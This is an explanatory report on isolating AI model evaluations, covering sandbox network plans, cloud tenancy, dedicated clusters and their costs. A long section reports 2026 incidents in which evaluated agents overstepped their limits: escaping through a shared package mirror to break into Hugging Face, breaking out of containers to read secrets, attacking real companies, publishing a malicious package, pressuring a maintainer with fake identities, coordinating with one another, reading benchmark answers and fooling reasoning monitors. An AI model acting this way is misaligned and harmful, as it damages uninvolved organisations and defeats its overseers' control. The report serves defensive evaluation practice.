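The agent was following instructions, so the experiment does not measure how often agents would do this unprompted. One danger is that an agent includes such details in a request to a permitted outside service. Another is that it recognises the test and behaves differently, perhaps by deliberately performing badly.

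The list of model names was a segmentation failure. The sandbox was allowed to use the interface, but the interface returned far more than the sandbox needed. An evaluator can fix this by returning only the model under test, and can give machines and accounts neutral names. It is harder to prevent a model from recognising the test, since AISI notes that an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

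### Comparing GPU clouds

Evaluators have little independent evidence on how well different GPU clouds separate their customers. Since March 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis has published the ClusterMAX ratings, which grade GPU clouds on criteria that include security, reliability, storage and price. The ratings may help an evaluator draw up a shortlist, but an overall grade cannot show whether a provider enforces its InfiniBand partitions in the switches or how it divides an NVLink domain.

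AISI's test of its own platform provides deeper evidence, but it covers only one organisation, and it examined staff accounts rather than accelerator links. A useful survey would test many providers in the same way. With each provider's permission, the tester would rent servers under two accounts and try every type of connection between them, over the ordinary network, the accelerator network, storage and the management system. An evaluator can commission a small version of this survey before signing a contract. A clean result would apply only to the routes tested and that day's settings, but it would be better evidence than a description of the design.

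### A plan for the example evaluation

For the invented evaluation, with its 2,000 sandboxes and four copies of the model, a reasonable plan gives each part only these connections and credentials:

| Part | Permitted connections | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Each sandbox | Downloads from the evaluation's own package mirror | None |
| Package mirror, filled before the runs | Replies to sandboxes only | None |
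| 20 instances of the evaluation program | Its own 100 sandboxes, the model's inference interface and its own results folder | Short-lived, for one job |
| Each copy of the model | The four servers that hold it, and read-only storage for the weights | Access to the weights only |
| Administrators | The management system, through a separate login | Short-lived personal credentials |

The private mirror removes the route from the sandbox to the internet. Tasks that need live websites should run as a separate group with their own filter, so that an exception for them doesn't give all 2,000 sandboxes internet access. The four copies of the model don't need to communicate, so each gets its own partition on the accelerator network. The NVLink connections don't need partitions if they stay within the server.

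The evaluation program is the most exposed part that remains, because it has to read whatever the sandboxes return and can reach both the model and the results. AISI has said that sandboxed agents may one day try to attack Inspect through this connection. Dividing the program into 20 instances limits the damage such an attack could do. Over two weeks, each instance handles 1,400 of the 28,000 transcripts, and an attacker who took over one should be unable to open the other 26,600.

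Before the first run, the evaluator should try every forbidden connection from inside a sandbox and from a model server, and repeat the test whenever the settings change. The evaluator should also test incoming connections from a machine outside the evaluation.

The plan still relies on the evaluation program, the mirror and the outbound filter working correctly. It also relies on the hypervisor under the sandboxes, the switches and network cards that enforce the partitions, and the storage system's permission checks. It relies most on the provider's management system and the staff who run it, because they can change the networks, partitions and accounts that every row of the table depends on.

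## Evaluations that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents under evaluation acted against real companies, websites and people unconnected to their tests. The best-known cases involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in environments run by OpenAI, AISI and the security-testing company Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating them as repeats of one escape. Different controls failed, so no single repair would have prevented them all.

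The cases fall into three kinds:

- A broken boundary is a working control that the agent defeats.
- A missing boundary is a control that the evaluator believes is in place but that nobody has set up correctly. The agent only has to use an open connection.
- An agent exceeds its instructions when the evaluator deliberately gives it access and it uses that access for something outside the task.

An evaluator can sort these cases by asking whether it meant to give the agent access and, if not, whether the agent had to defeat anything to get it. A stronger sandbox helps mainly when the agent broke through a boundary. If the boundary was missing, a check before the run can find the gap. If the agent was given access but exceeded its instructions, the evaluator needs to narrow the access, clarify the instructions or add a monitor that can stop the agent.

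### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case began in OpenAI's research environment. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards against dangerous hacking turned off. Each run's container had no direct internet access and got its software from an internal package mirror.

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

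| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the mirror, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents first get internet access that OpenAI did not intend |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The mirror fails, and staff discover that agents had gained administrator control of it |
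| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt mirror |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

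This was a broken boundary. Agents got out through a shared service that their sandboxes had permission to use, an example of transitive reach. OpenAI's block on direct traffic worked on 9 July, when an agent that had gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet.

The incident looks less like a sudden escape given that agents had unintended internet access 54 days before the alert that ended the evaluation, and an internal team noticed some of it at the time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating with one another, so they treated the mirror's July failure as a problem with one piece of software. They closed the flaw they had found, but agents reached the internet through a different one less than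 two days after the rebuilt mirror came online. The mirror's developer, JFrog, has since fixed the flaw behind the July escape.

The agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process users' datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions in all, most of which failed.

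Impossible tasks seem to have been an important reason that agents reached outside systems. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the mirror. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look outside the sandbox, so removing broken tasks can reduce attempts to get out without changing the sandbox.

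The agents used a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They entered over the internet through an application that the customer had made public without requiring a login, so the incident is not evidence that one cloud tenant can break into another's machine. Modal says that its platform and isolation were not compromised. No cloud provider's separation between customers failed, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

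A second boundary failed on 19 July. Agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container onto the machine running it, and then moved through OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role in that intrusion.

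### OpenAI's redesign

Within about a day of the alert, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers off from the mirror, which it later removed from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a microVM and initially blocked all outgoing traffic.

The longer-term design assumes that agents will sometimes defeat one of its parts:

- High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
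- Two separate network layers restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. Technical controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk workloads may get web content only from a cache.
- New tools will let staff stop every evaluation of a given type at once. On 19 July, responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert.

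The two network layers are valuable only if they fail independently. If they do, an agent that could defeat each layer 1 time in 100 would defeat both 1 time in 10,000. But if both layers trust the same service, an agent that takes over that service may get past both at once, and the risk is again close to 1 in 100. The web cache has the same position in the new design as the mirror had in the old one, so it probably needs the most testing.

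OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

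That estimate was made with hindsight, and an alert alone would not have been enough. Staff received one on 27 June, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and decided the run could continue. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the better monitor, because it changes what happens when staff are unsure.

### Irregular's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three took place in test environments run by Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests models for several developers.

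Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. This was a missing boundary, and none of the models had to break out of anything:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
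- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

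The evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the organisations its models attacked.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often an agent with internet access misbehaves. Anthropic searched runs in which it thought access was possible and has not said how many had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among them would be far higher.

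The same environments also affected other developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests that were meant to be isolated. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that one model had exploited a real website whose domain matched that of a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site.

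Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. A press report that the model also altered the company's internal systems remains unconfirmed. ComplexDiscovery identifies the evaluator as Irregular, whose spokesperson attributed the incident to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

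The three developers' disclosures therefore probably reflect one mistake. They are good evidence that one evaluator's error can affect several developers at once, but weak evidence that many evaluators leave connections open. A developer that sends its models to an outside tester depends on the tester's network as much as on its own.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Simply trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the open connections.

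Anthropic's new practices also change the wording of prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If a model is wrongly told it has no internet access and then reaches a real website, it has a reason to think the site is part of the simulation. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when the network settings are wrong.

Anthropic also looked for similar problems in recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. It found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. In runs that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

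### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

In AISI's test, the agents attacked a simulated network and had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, none of them tried to break out of their virtual machines, so this counts as a case of agents exceeding their instructions.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which leaves one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

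| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had no incidents, but this is only slightly reassuring. If each of their runs had carried the same 3% risk as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the chance of seeing no incident in 44 runs would still have been more than a quarter.

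In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Separate virtual machines also failed to isolate the runs from one another, because agents could share resources through the open internet. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A run that gets help from an earlier run no longer measures what the model can do alone.

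OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think these problems fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

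AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic managed. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring only detected it on 28 July, when it flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself with a tool designed to stop the behaviour. AISI is now adding such monitoring and finer network controls to its simulated networks, and staff must justify internet access for each evaluation. Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

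In a smaller case, internet access spoiled a benchmark score without leading to a break-in. The US testing firm Frontier Security ran an AISI benchmark on Kimi K3, the open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed access to GitHub for package maintenance. The model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. Like AISI's agents, it used a permitted connection in a way the evaluator had not intended.

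### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases from its evaluations and its staff's ordinary use of Claude. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
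- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents. In most of these cases, Claude already had web access and did more with it than it should have. The link-shortening cases are closer to a broken boundary, because the fetching tool was supposed to enforce the limits.

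*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access. This was stricter than the practices Anthropic had published in August, which allowed internet access in some evaluations if the evaluator could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds.

The suspension is a sensible precaution, but it prevents Anthropic from using those evaluations to see how a model behaves on live websites, where the October problems appeared. Some of these tests can use saved or simulated websites instead, though a model may recognise them as artificial. The suspension also covers only evaluations, so it would not by itself prevent similar behaviour when staff use Claude for their work.

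### Which layer fails first

| Case | Kind of failure | What the agents reached | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | Broken boundary | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and accounts at other services | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Missing boundary | Systems of several organisations | Anthropic, in a later review |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Missing boundary | A real website | Irregular |
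| Meta's model at Irregular | Missing boundary | An unnamed company | Not public |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Exceeded instructions | GitHub, its users and other outside services | AISI, after three days |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | Exceeded instructions | Benchmark answers on GitHub | Frontier Security |
| Anthropic's October cases | Mostly exceeded instructions | Real websites | Anthropic |

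In every evaluation that was meant to have no internet access, network isolation was the first control to fail. At Irregular the connection was open, and at OpenAI a permitted service provided a route to the internet. In the remaining cases the evaluator had chosen to connect the agent, and no other control limited what the agent did online. None of the published accounts describes a virtual machine escape, although container isolation failed at OpenAI.

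Hypervisors can still fail to contain an agent. In the virtual machine tests, an agent could break out of an ordinary guest when asked to. An agent trying to finish a task will usually take an easier route if there is one, and there was one in these cases. As evaluators close their networks, agents may put more effort into attacking the host.

For now, an evaluator with limited time should test its connections and shared services before paying for a stronger sandbox. Dedicated servers would have made little difference to the intrusions described here, because the agents did not reach their victims through shared hardware.

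Monitoring was the next layer to fail. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had noticed anything, so evaluators cannot rely on affected organisations to alert them.

### How far the disclosures can be trusted

Almost all of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own mistakes. They have transcripts and network records that outsiders lack, but they also decide what to search for and what to publish, and their first accounts may be wrong even when honest.

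Anthropic revised its account of its three incidents within six weeks. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model alignment failure, and said that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

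Further tests also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a group of runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A much wider search of transcripts then found no others of similar severity, which makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious case in the records it keeps.

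However, an automated search can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

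OpenAI also disclosed more over time. Forlini's timeline from late July, based on what the companies had disclosed by then, begins with the attack on 9 July. The later technical report dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. The central events are much more certain because Hugging Face, the victim, also investigated, and its records matched OpenAI's. Meta has not published a full report, so outsiders know far less about its case.

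The number of disclosures is a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report. Outside reviews can help. OpenAI involved METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in assessing its models' behaviour. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

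Transcripts record only what the agents did, so even a complete review would not show whether another tenant or the cloud provider had copied an evaluator's weights or test questions in 2026. The lack of such cases in these disclosures is therefore very weak evidence that shared datacentres kept evaluations confidential.

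## Dedicated and air-gapped clusters and what they cost

An evaluator who does not want to rely on a provider's switches, management system or staff can move to hardware that fewer people use. "Dedicated" can mean anything from one server for two weeks to a building with no outside connection, so an evaluator needs to know which shared parts each option removes.

### From a shared server to an air gap

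A shared server runs several customers' guests at the same time. An evaluator who rents the whole server is its only customer, but the provider's hypervisor still runs on it. Bare metal is a whole server without that hypervisor, so the customer's own operating system controls the hardware directly.

A dedicated cluster in a provider's building is a group of servers reserved for one organisation, ideally with their own network and storage. An evaluator that uses its own site also runs the building and employs its staff. The most isolated option is an air-gapped site.

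| Step | Shared parts that disappear | Shared parts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Other customers on the host | The provider's hypervisor, network, storage, login system and staff; earlier and later users of the hardware |
| Bare metal | The provider's hypervisor | The rest of the above, including firmware that an earlier user may have changed |
| Dedicated cluster | Neighbours on the network and storage, if the contract covers them | The provider's staff, login system and usually its management system |
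| Own site | The provider | The manufacturers' firmware, the evaluator's own login system, its other teams and the internet connection |
| Air-gapped site | Every network route to the outside | Staff, files that people carry in, and other runs on the same machines |

Product names do not always show how much isolation a customer is paying for. AWS sells short reservations of accelerators called Capacity Blocks, which it says support "default tenancy only". They therefore do not include its option for hardware reserved to one customer. A virtual machine with eight GPUs very probably fills its physical server anyway, but an evaluator who depends on this should get written confirmation from AWS.

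### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware is low-level software stored in the server's components, such as the motherboard, network cards and accelerators, so erasing the disks does not remove it. A hypervisor normally keeps guests away from most firmware, but a bare-metal customer has administrator rights over the machine and may be able to change some of it. Bare metal therefore removes the risk of a flaw in the provider's hypervisor but adds the risk of running on firmware modified by the previous customer.

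The management controller is particularly sensitive. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets the provider restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium found that a change to this controller's firmware on an IBM bare-metal server survived IBM's cleaning between customers. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on each server before giving it to another customer.

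An evaluator should ask whether the provider reinstalls or checks the firmware of every component between customers, not just the management controller. The evaluator's own agent could also leave changes for the next customer if it escapes from a microVM onto the bare-metal server itself, so the evaluator should report any such escape before returning the server.

Long reservations reduce this risk because the hardware passes between customers less often. An evaluator who rents servers for 26 separate fortnights may depend on the provider's cleaning 26 times, while one who keeps the same servers for a year depends on it once, at the start.

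### Rules that require physical separation

The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets out when US Department of Defense cloud data needs separate hardware. It sorts information into numbered impact levels.

| Level | Separation from customers outside the federal government | Separation between federal customers |
|---|---|---|
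| 4 | Strong virtual separation | Strong virtual separation |
| 5 | Physical | Virtual is enough |
| 6 (up to SECRET) | Physical, in a closed enclave | Virtual is enough |

The reasons DISA lists are flaws in virtualisation, programming interfaces and management systems, and the access that a provider's privileged staff have to customers' data. These match the weak points in the public record.

The guide is less clear about Level 5 than the table suggests. A general passage allows logical separation at Levels 2, 4 and 5, but the passage on Level 5 requires physical separation and is marked as under review. Microsoft and the consultancy InfusionPoints (2024) both treat physical separation as mandatory at Level 5.

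DISA counts the network and the provider's hardware management systems as part of the infrastructure, so a few whole servers in an ordinary cloud would not be dedicated infrastructure. InfusionPoints notes that an earlier edition accepted isolated Level 5 work on separate computing and storage hardware inside a Level 4 cloud, and that the current edition no longer lists this option.

Equipment can be physically separated within a shared building, although Level 6 needs a facility approved for classified work. Under certain conditions, DISA treats equipment in a commercial datacentre as being on the department's own premises. The equipment must have its own management systems and be in a cage, a room or at least locked cabinets. An electronic entry system must record everyone who goes in and out, and cameras must cover the entrance. A private evaluator could put much the same terms in a contract.

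According to Microsoft, a Level 5 provider must ensure that only its employees who are US citizens could access the data. This reduces the number of people who could read it, but any of them could still make a mistake.

These rules protect data from outsiders. They allow virtual separation between the federal customers inside, on the assumption that those customers can be trusted. That assumption fails when an evaluator brings in a hacking agent. Even a SECRET cloud would be a poor place for such a test if the sandboxes shared hosts with another agency's work.

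DISA's encryption rules are easier to apply to evaluations. The customer must be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only it controls. A customer that leaves can then destroy the keys to make the data unreadable, without relying on the provider to erase anything.

### Accelerator prices in late 2026

Prices for the same chip vary widely with the length of the commitment. The table's prices for short reservations come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and those for longer AWS commitments come from a third-party calculator, Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*. Holori's discounts imply an on-demand price of about $114 an hour for a server with eight B200s. The table also includes a list price from CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* and market estimates from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

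| Accelerator and terms | Dollars per accelerator-hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| B200, AWS on demand | About 14.25 | April 2026 |
| B200, AWS one-year commitment | 11.22 | April 2026 |
| B200, AWS three-year commitment to one type of machine | 6.15 | April 2026 |
| B200, AWS short reservation | 12.36 | August 2026 |
| B200, AWS GovCloud short reservation | 12.87 | August 2026 |
| GB200, AWS short reservation | 10.58 | August 2026 |
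| B300, AWS short reservation | 14.04 | August 2026 |
| B200, CoreWeave list price | 8.60 | December 2025 |
| B200, market estimate | 9.52 | November 2026 |
| B300, market estimate | 10.85 | November 2026 |

GovCloud is a separate group of AWS regions for US government work and other regulated data, with a more restricted group of customers than AWS's ordinary regions. Its accelerators cost only about 4% more.

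CoreWeave's list price is a poor guide to what its large customers pay. CloudZero reports discounts of up to 60% for capacity reserved under negotiated multi-year contracts, and says there is no public table of these rates. A 60% discount would bring the price of a B200 to $3.44 an hour, but an evaluator with 16 servers has much less bargaining power than the companies that sign the biggest contracts.

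The GPU rental market was unsettled in late 2026. AWS raised its short-reservation prices by about 20% on 1 July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Another increase probably followed in October. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists an H100 at $5.97, up from $5.19 in August. If the B200 rose by the same 15%, it now costs about $14.20. But a few weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia chips. An evaluator should get new quotes before relying on any of these figures, and should be wary of fixing a price for years.

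### When a reservation pays for itself

Let p be the hourly price of renting only when needed, and r the hourly price of a reservation that runs all year. The reservation costs r for every hour, whether or not anyone uses it. If the evaluator needs the cluster for a fraction u of the year, renting when needed costs an average of p × u for each hour of the year. The two costs are equal when

u = r / p.

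The hypothetical evaluation uses 128 accelerators for 336 hours, or 43,008 accelerator-hours. Reserving them for a year means paying for 1,121,280 accelerator-hours, enough for 26 such evaluations. If the reserved price is 60% of the ordinary price, the reservation breaks even when the cluster is busy for 60% of the year, which is about 16 evaluations.

At AWS's August price for B200s, one evaluation costs about $531,000. A one-year commitment for the same 128 accelerators costs about $12.6 million. The break-even point depends heavily on which short-term price the evaluator would otherwise pay:

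| Commitment | Alternative | Break-even use | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one year | AWS on demand | 79% | About 21 |
| AWS, one year | AWS short reservation | 91% | About 24 |
| AWS, one year | November market estimate | 118% | Impossible |
| AWS, three years | AWS on demand | 43% | About 11 |
| AWS, three years | AWS short reservation | 50% | About 13 |
| AWS, three years | November market estimate | 65% | About 17 |

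The 21% discount for a one-year commitment is measured against the on-demand price, but a planned two-week evaluation can use the cheaper short reservation. Before the July increase, that reservation cost about $10.30 an hour, less than the one-year rate, so the commitment would have cost more even if the cluster were always busy.

The three-year commitment looks much better, but it costs about $20.7 million in total. It also ties the evaluator to one type of machine, which the models it has to test may outgrow.

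Customers get these discounts for committing to long contracts, not for paying for isolation. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same pattern in much larger deals. Providers earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity on contracts of three to six months, but between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. An evaluator that commits for five years may get a low price and still share the provider's network and storage with other customers.

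### Costs outside the hourly price

Idle time is the largest extra cost. If two days pass between evaluations, only 22 fit into a year, too few for the one-year commitment to cost less than AWS's short reservations. The evaluator could rent out the idle days, and brokers told The Information that some AI startups were looking for ways to deal with surplus servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). But subletting brings other users back onto the hardware, which defeats the purpose of dedicating it.

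A dedicated cluster also needs staff. If the evaluator hires four extra engineers at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, the cluster costs another $1 million a year and has to replace about two more rented evaluations annually to break even.

Those engineers would have to make the urgent fixes that a cloud provider makes for its customers. A team of four has far fewer machines to update than OVHcloud, which needed a week to patch its hosts against Januscape, but the team may have nobody on duty when a vulnerability is announced. Each day the cluster is down for repairs wastes about $34,000 at the one-year price.

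Confidential computing adds to the cost of using rented hardware, and an evaluator can often avoid this extra cost by working at its own site. A 3% slowdown adds about $16,000 to the cost of the example, and the 28% loss measured with unsuitable software would add about $207,000. Saving even the larger amount would not justify reserving hardware for a year to run occasional evaluations.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Customers can book a Capacity Block up to eight weeks ahead and keep it for up to six months, according to AWS (2026), but only if capacity is free. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent. For an evaluator with less than a week to test a model, as AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cluster that is always ready may be worth its price even if it is idle for most of the year.

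### Buying a cluster

NVIDIA uses $5 million as the hardware cost of a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The example needs two racks, so the hardware would cost about $10 million. NVIDIA uses this figure to argue how profitable the rack is, so it has a reason to give a low one.

Cape Fear Advisors quote NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as putting the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. This figure includes the building. At that rate, the cluster would cost $15 million if its two racks and their cooling need 0.3 megawatts. A site this small would probably cost more per megawatt than one a few thousand times larger.

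Spread over five years, $15 million is $3 million a year. The four engineers and about $260,000 for electricity, at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, bring the annual total to roughly $4.3 million. Renting 128 GB200s from AWS for one evaluation costs about $455,000, so ownership would pay off at nine or ten evaluations a year. If the hardware is useful for only three years, the break-even point rises to about 14 evaluations a year.

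Ownership can therefore be cheaper than a one-year rental for an organisation that evaluates models all the time. However, the estimate leaves out interest, guards, the months of building work before the first test, and the risk that the next generation of models will need different hardware.

### Are air-gapped sites too small?

It is technically feasible to build an air-gapped site large enough for an evaluation the size of the example. Two racks hold 144 accelerators and need only a modest room with unusually good power and cooling. At the example's rate, 128 accelerators would take about ten weeks to produce 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review.

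Governments already have much larger isolated machines. El Capitan, the US supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons simulations, has tens of thousands of accelerators, but an outside evaluator cannot rent part of it for two weeks to test a commercial AI model.

There are few public figures for rentable air-gapped capacity. AWS lets a GovCloud customer reserve up to 64 servers (512 accelerators) at once, four times as many as the example needs. But GovCloud is not air-gapped, so this figure is evidence only about restricted clouds. Google sells an air-gapped appliance, and Google Cloud says defence customers have sole physical custody of theirs. This keeps the provider's staff away from the hardware, but one appliance is a poor guide to the capacity of a whole site.

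The size problem with air-gapped sites is mainly that few evaluators have access to a large one. More money and time can fix that, but they cannot restore access to live websites and outside tools, or get a developer to bring its weights into someone else's building.

### Is a dedicated cluster worth it?

The case for a dedicated cluster starts from the claim that sharing hardware with strangers is a main risk. This is well supported for the evaluator's keys and test questions, since researchers have read memory beyond their own guests on production hosts at DigitalOcean, Google and Vercel. If the agent under test can hack, the strangers are also at risk, because they are the first people an escape could harm.

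The best-documented breakout, the one at OpenAI, involved no other tenants. This is a very strong objection to dedicated hardware as a general means of containment. The objection is weaker when the hardware is meant to protect confidentiality, because theft through shared hardware may leave no trace.

Supporters of dedicated clusters also have to show that dedication isolates an evaluation from other customers. Renting a whole server keeps them off that host during the rental, but they may still share the accelerator network and storage system, and one of them may have used the same server the week before. An evaluator who pays for a "dedicated cluster" without asking about these parts may still be exposed to most of the customers it wanted to avoid.

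Renting whole accelerator servers for security adds almost no cost, because a large model needs all eight GPUs in a standard server anyway, and CloudZero reports that CoreWeave rents these servers only as a unit. Reserving a cluster for a year is much more expensive. An evaluator that runs six evaluations a year would pay about $9.4 million more for AWS's one-year commitment than for six short reservations, or about $1.6 million more per evaluation. Spending that money on network tests, live monitoring and staff to watch the alarms would probably improve safety more.

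A dedicated cluster is easier to justify for an organisation that runs more than about ten evaluations a year, because it can own one at little or no extra cost. The case is also stronger if the organisation tests hacking agents with their safeguards off, since it has a duty to people who never agreed to share a server with those agents.

### Is sharing good enough?

People who favour shared clouds argue that a large provider maintains its systems better than an evaluator could. DigitalOcean's live patching in November 2026 and AWS's precautions against side channels support this argument. But a provider has to leave features on for customers who want them, while an evaluator with its own hosts can turn off nested virtualisation and everything else its tests don't need. A competent small team may therefore have fewer flaws to fix, although a careless one will be worse off than in the cloud.

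Sharing is cheaper for occasional use. Recent price changes also favour its most extreme form, in which the evaluator tests a model through the developer's public interface. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices fell sharply. An evaluator who pays by the token has no servers to leave idle, but the developer can see the test questions.

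The argument for sharing also depends on whether other controls can handle the risks of having neighbours. They probably can for a test of everyday tasks, but a long hacking test is different because a flaw like PwnEscape can get past a well-built microVM, and the neighbours have no say in what the evaluator runs beside them.

### Mixed designs

An evaluation's model servers and sandboxes can run on different kinds of hardware because they need different protection. The model servers hold valuable weights and run software that the evaluator chose. The sandboxes run code that may be hostile, but they hold little of value. In the example, the evaluator could sensibly rent 16 whole accelerator servers for two weeks and put the sandboxes on separate bare-metal machines that nobody else uses.

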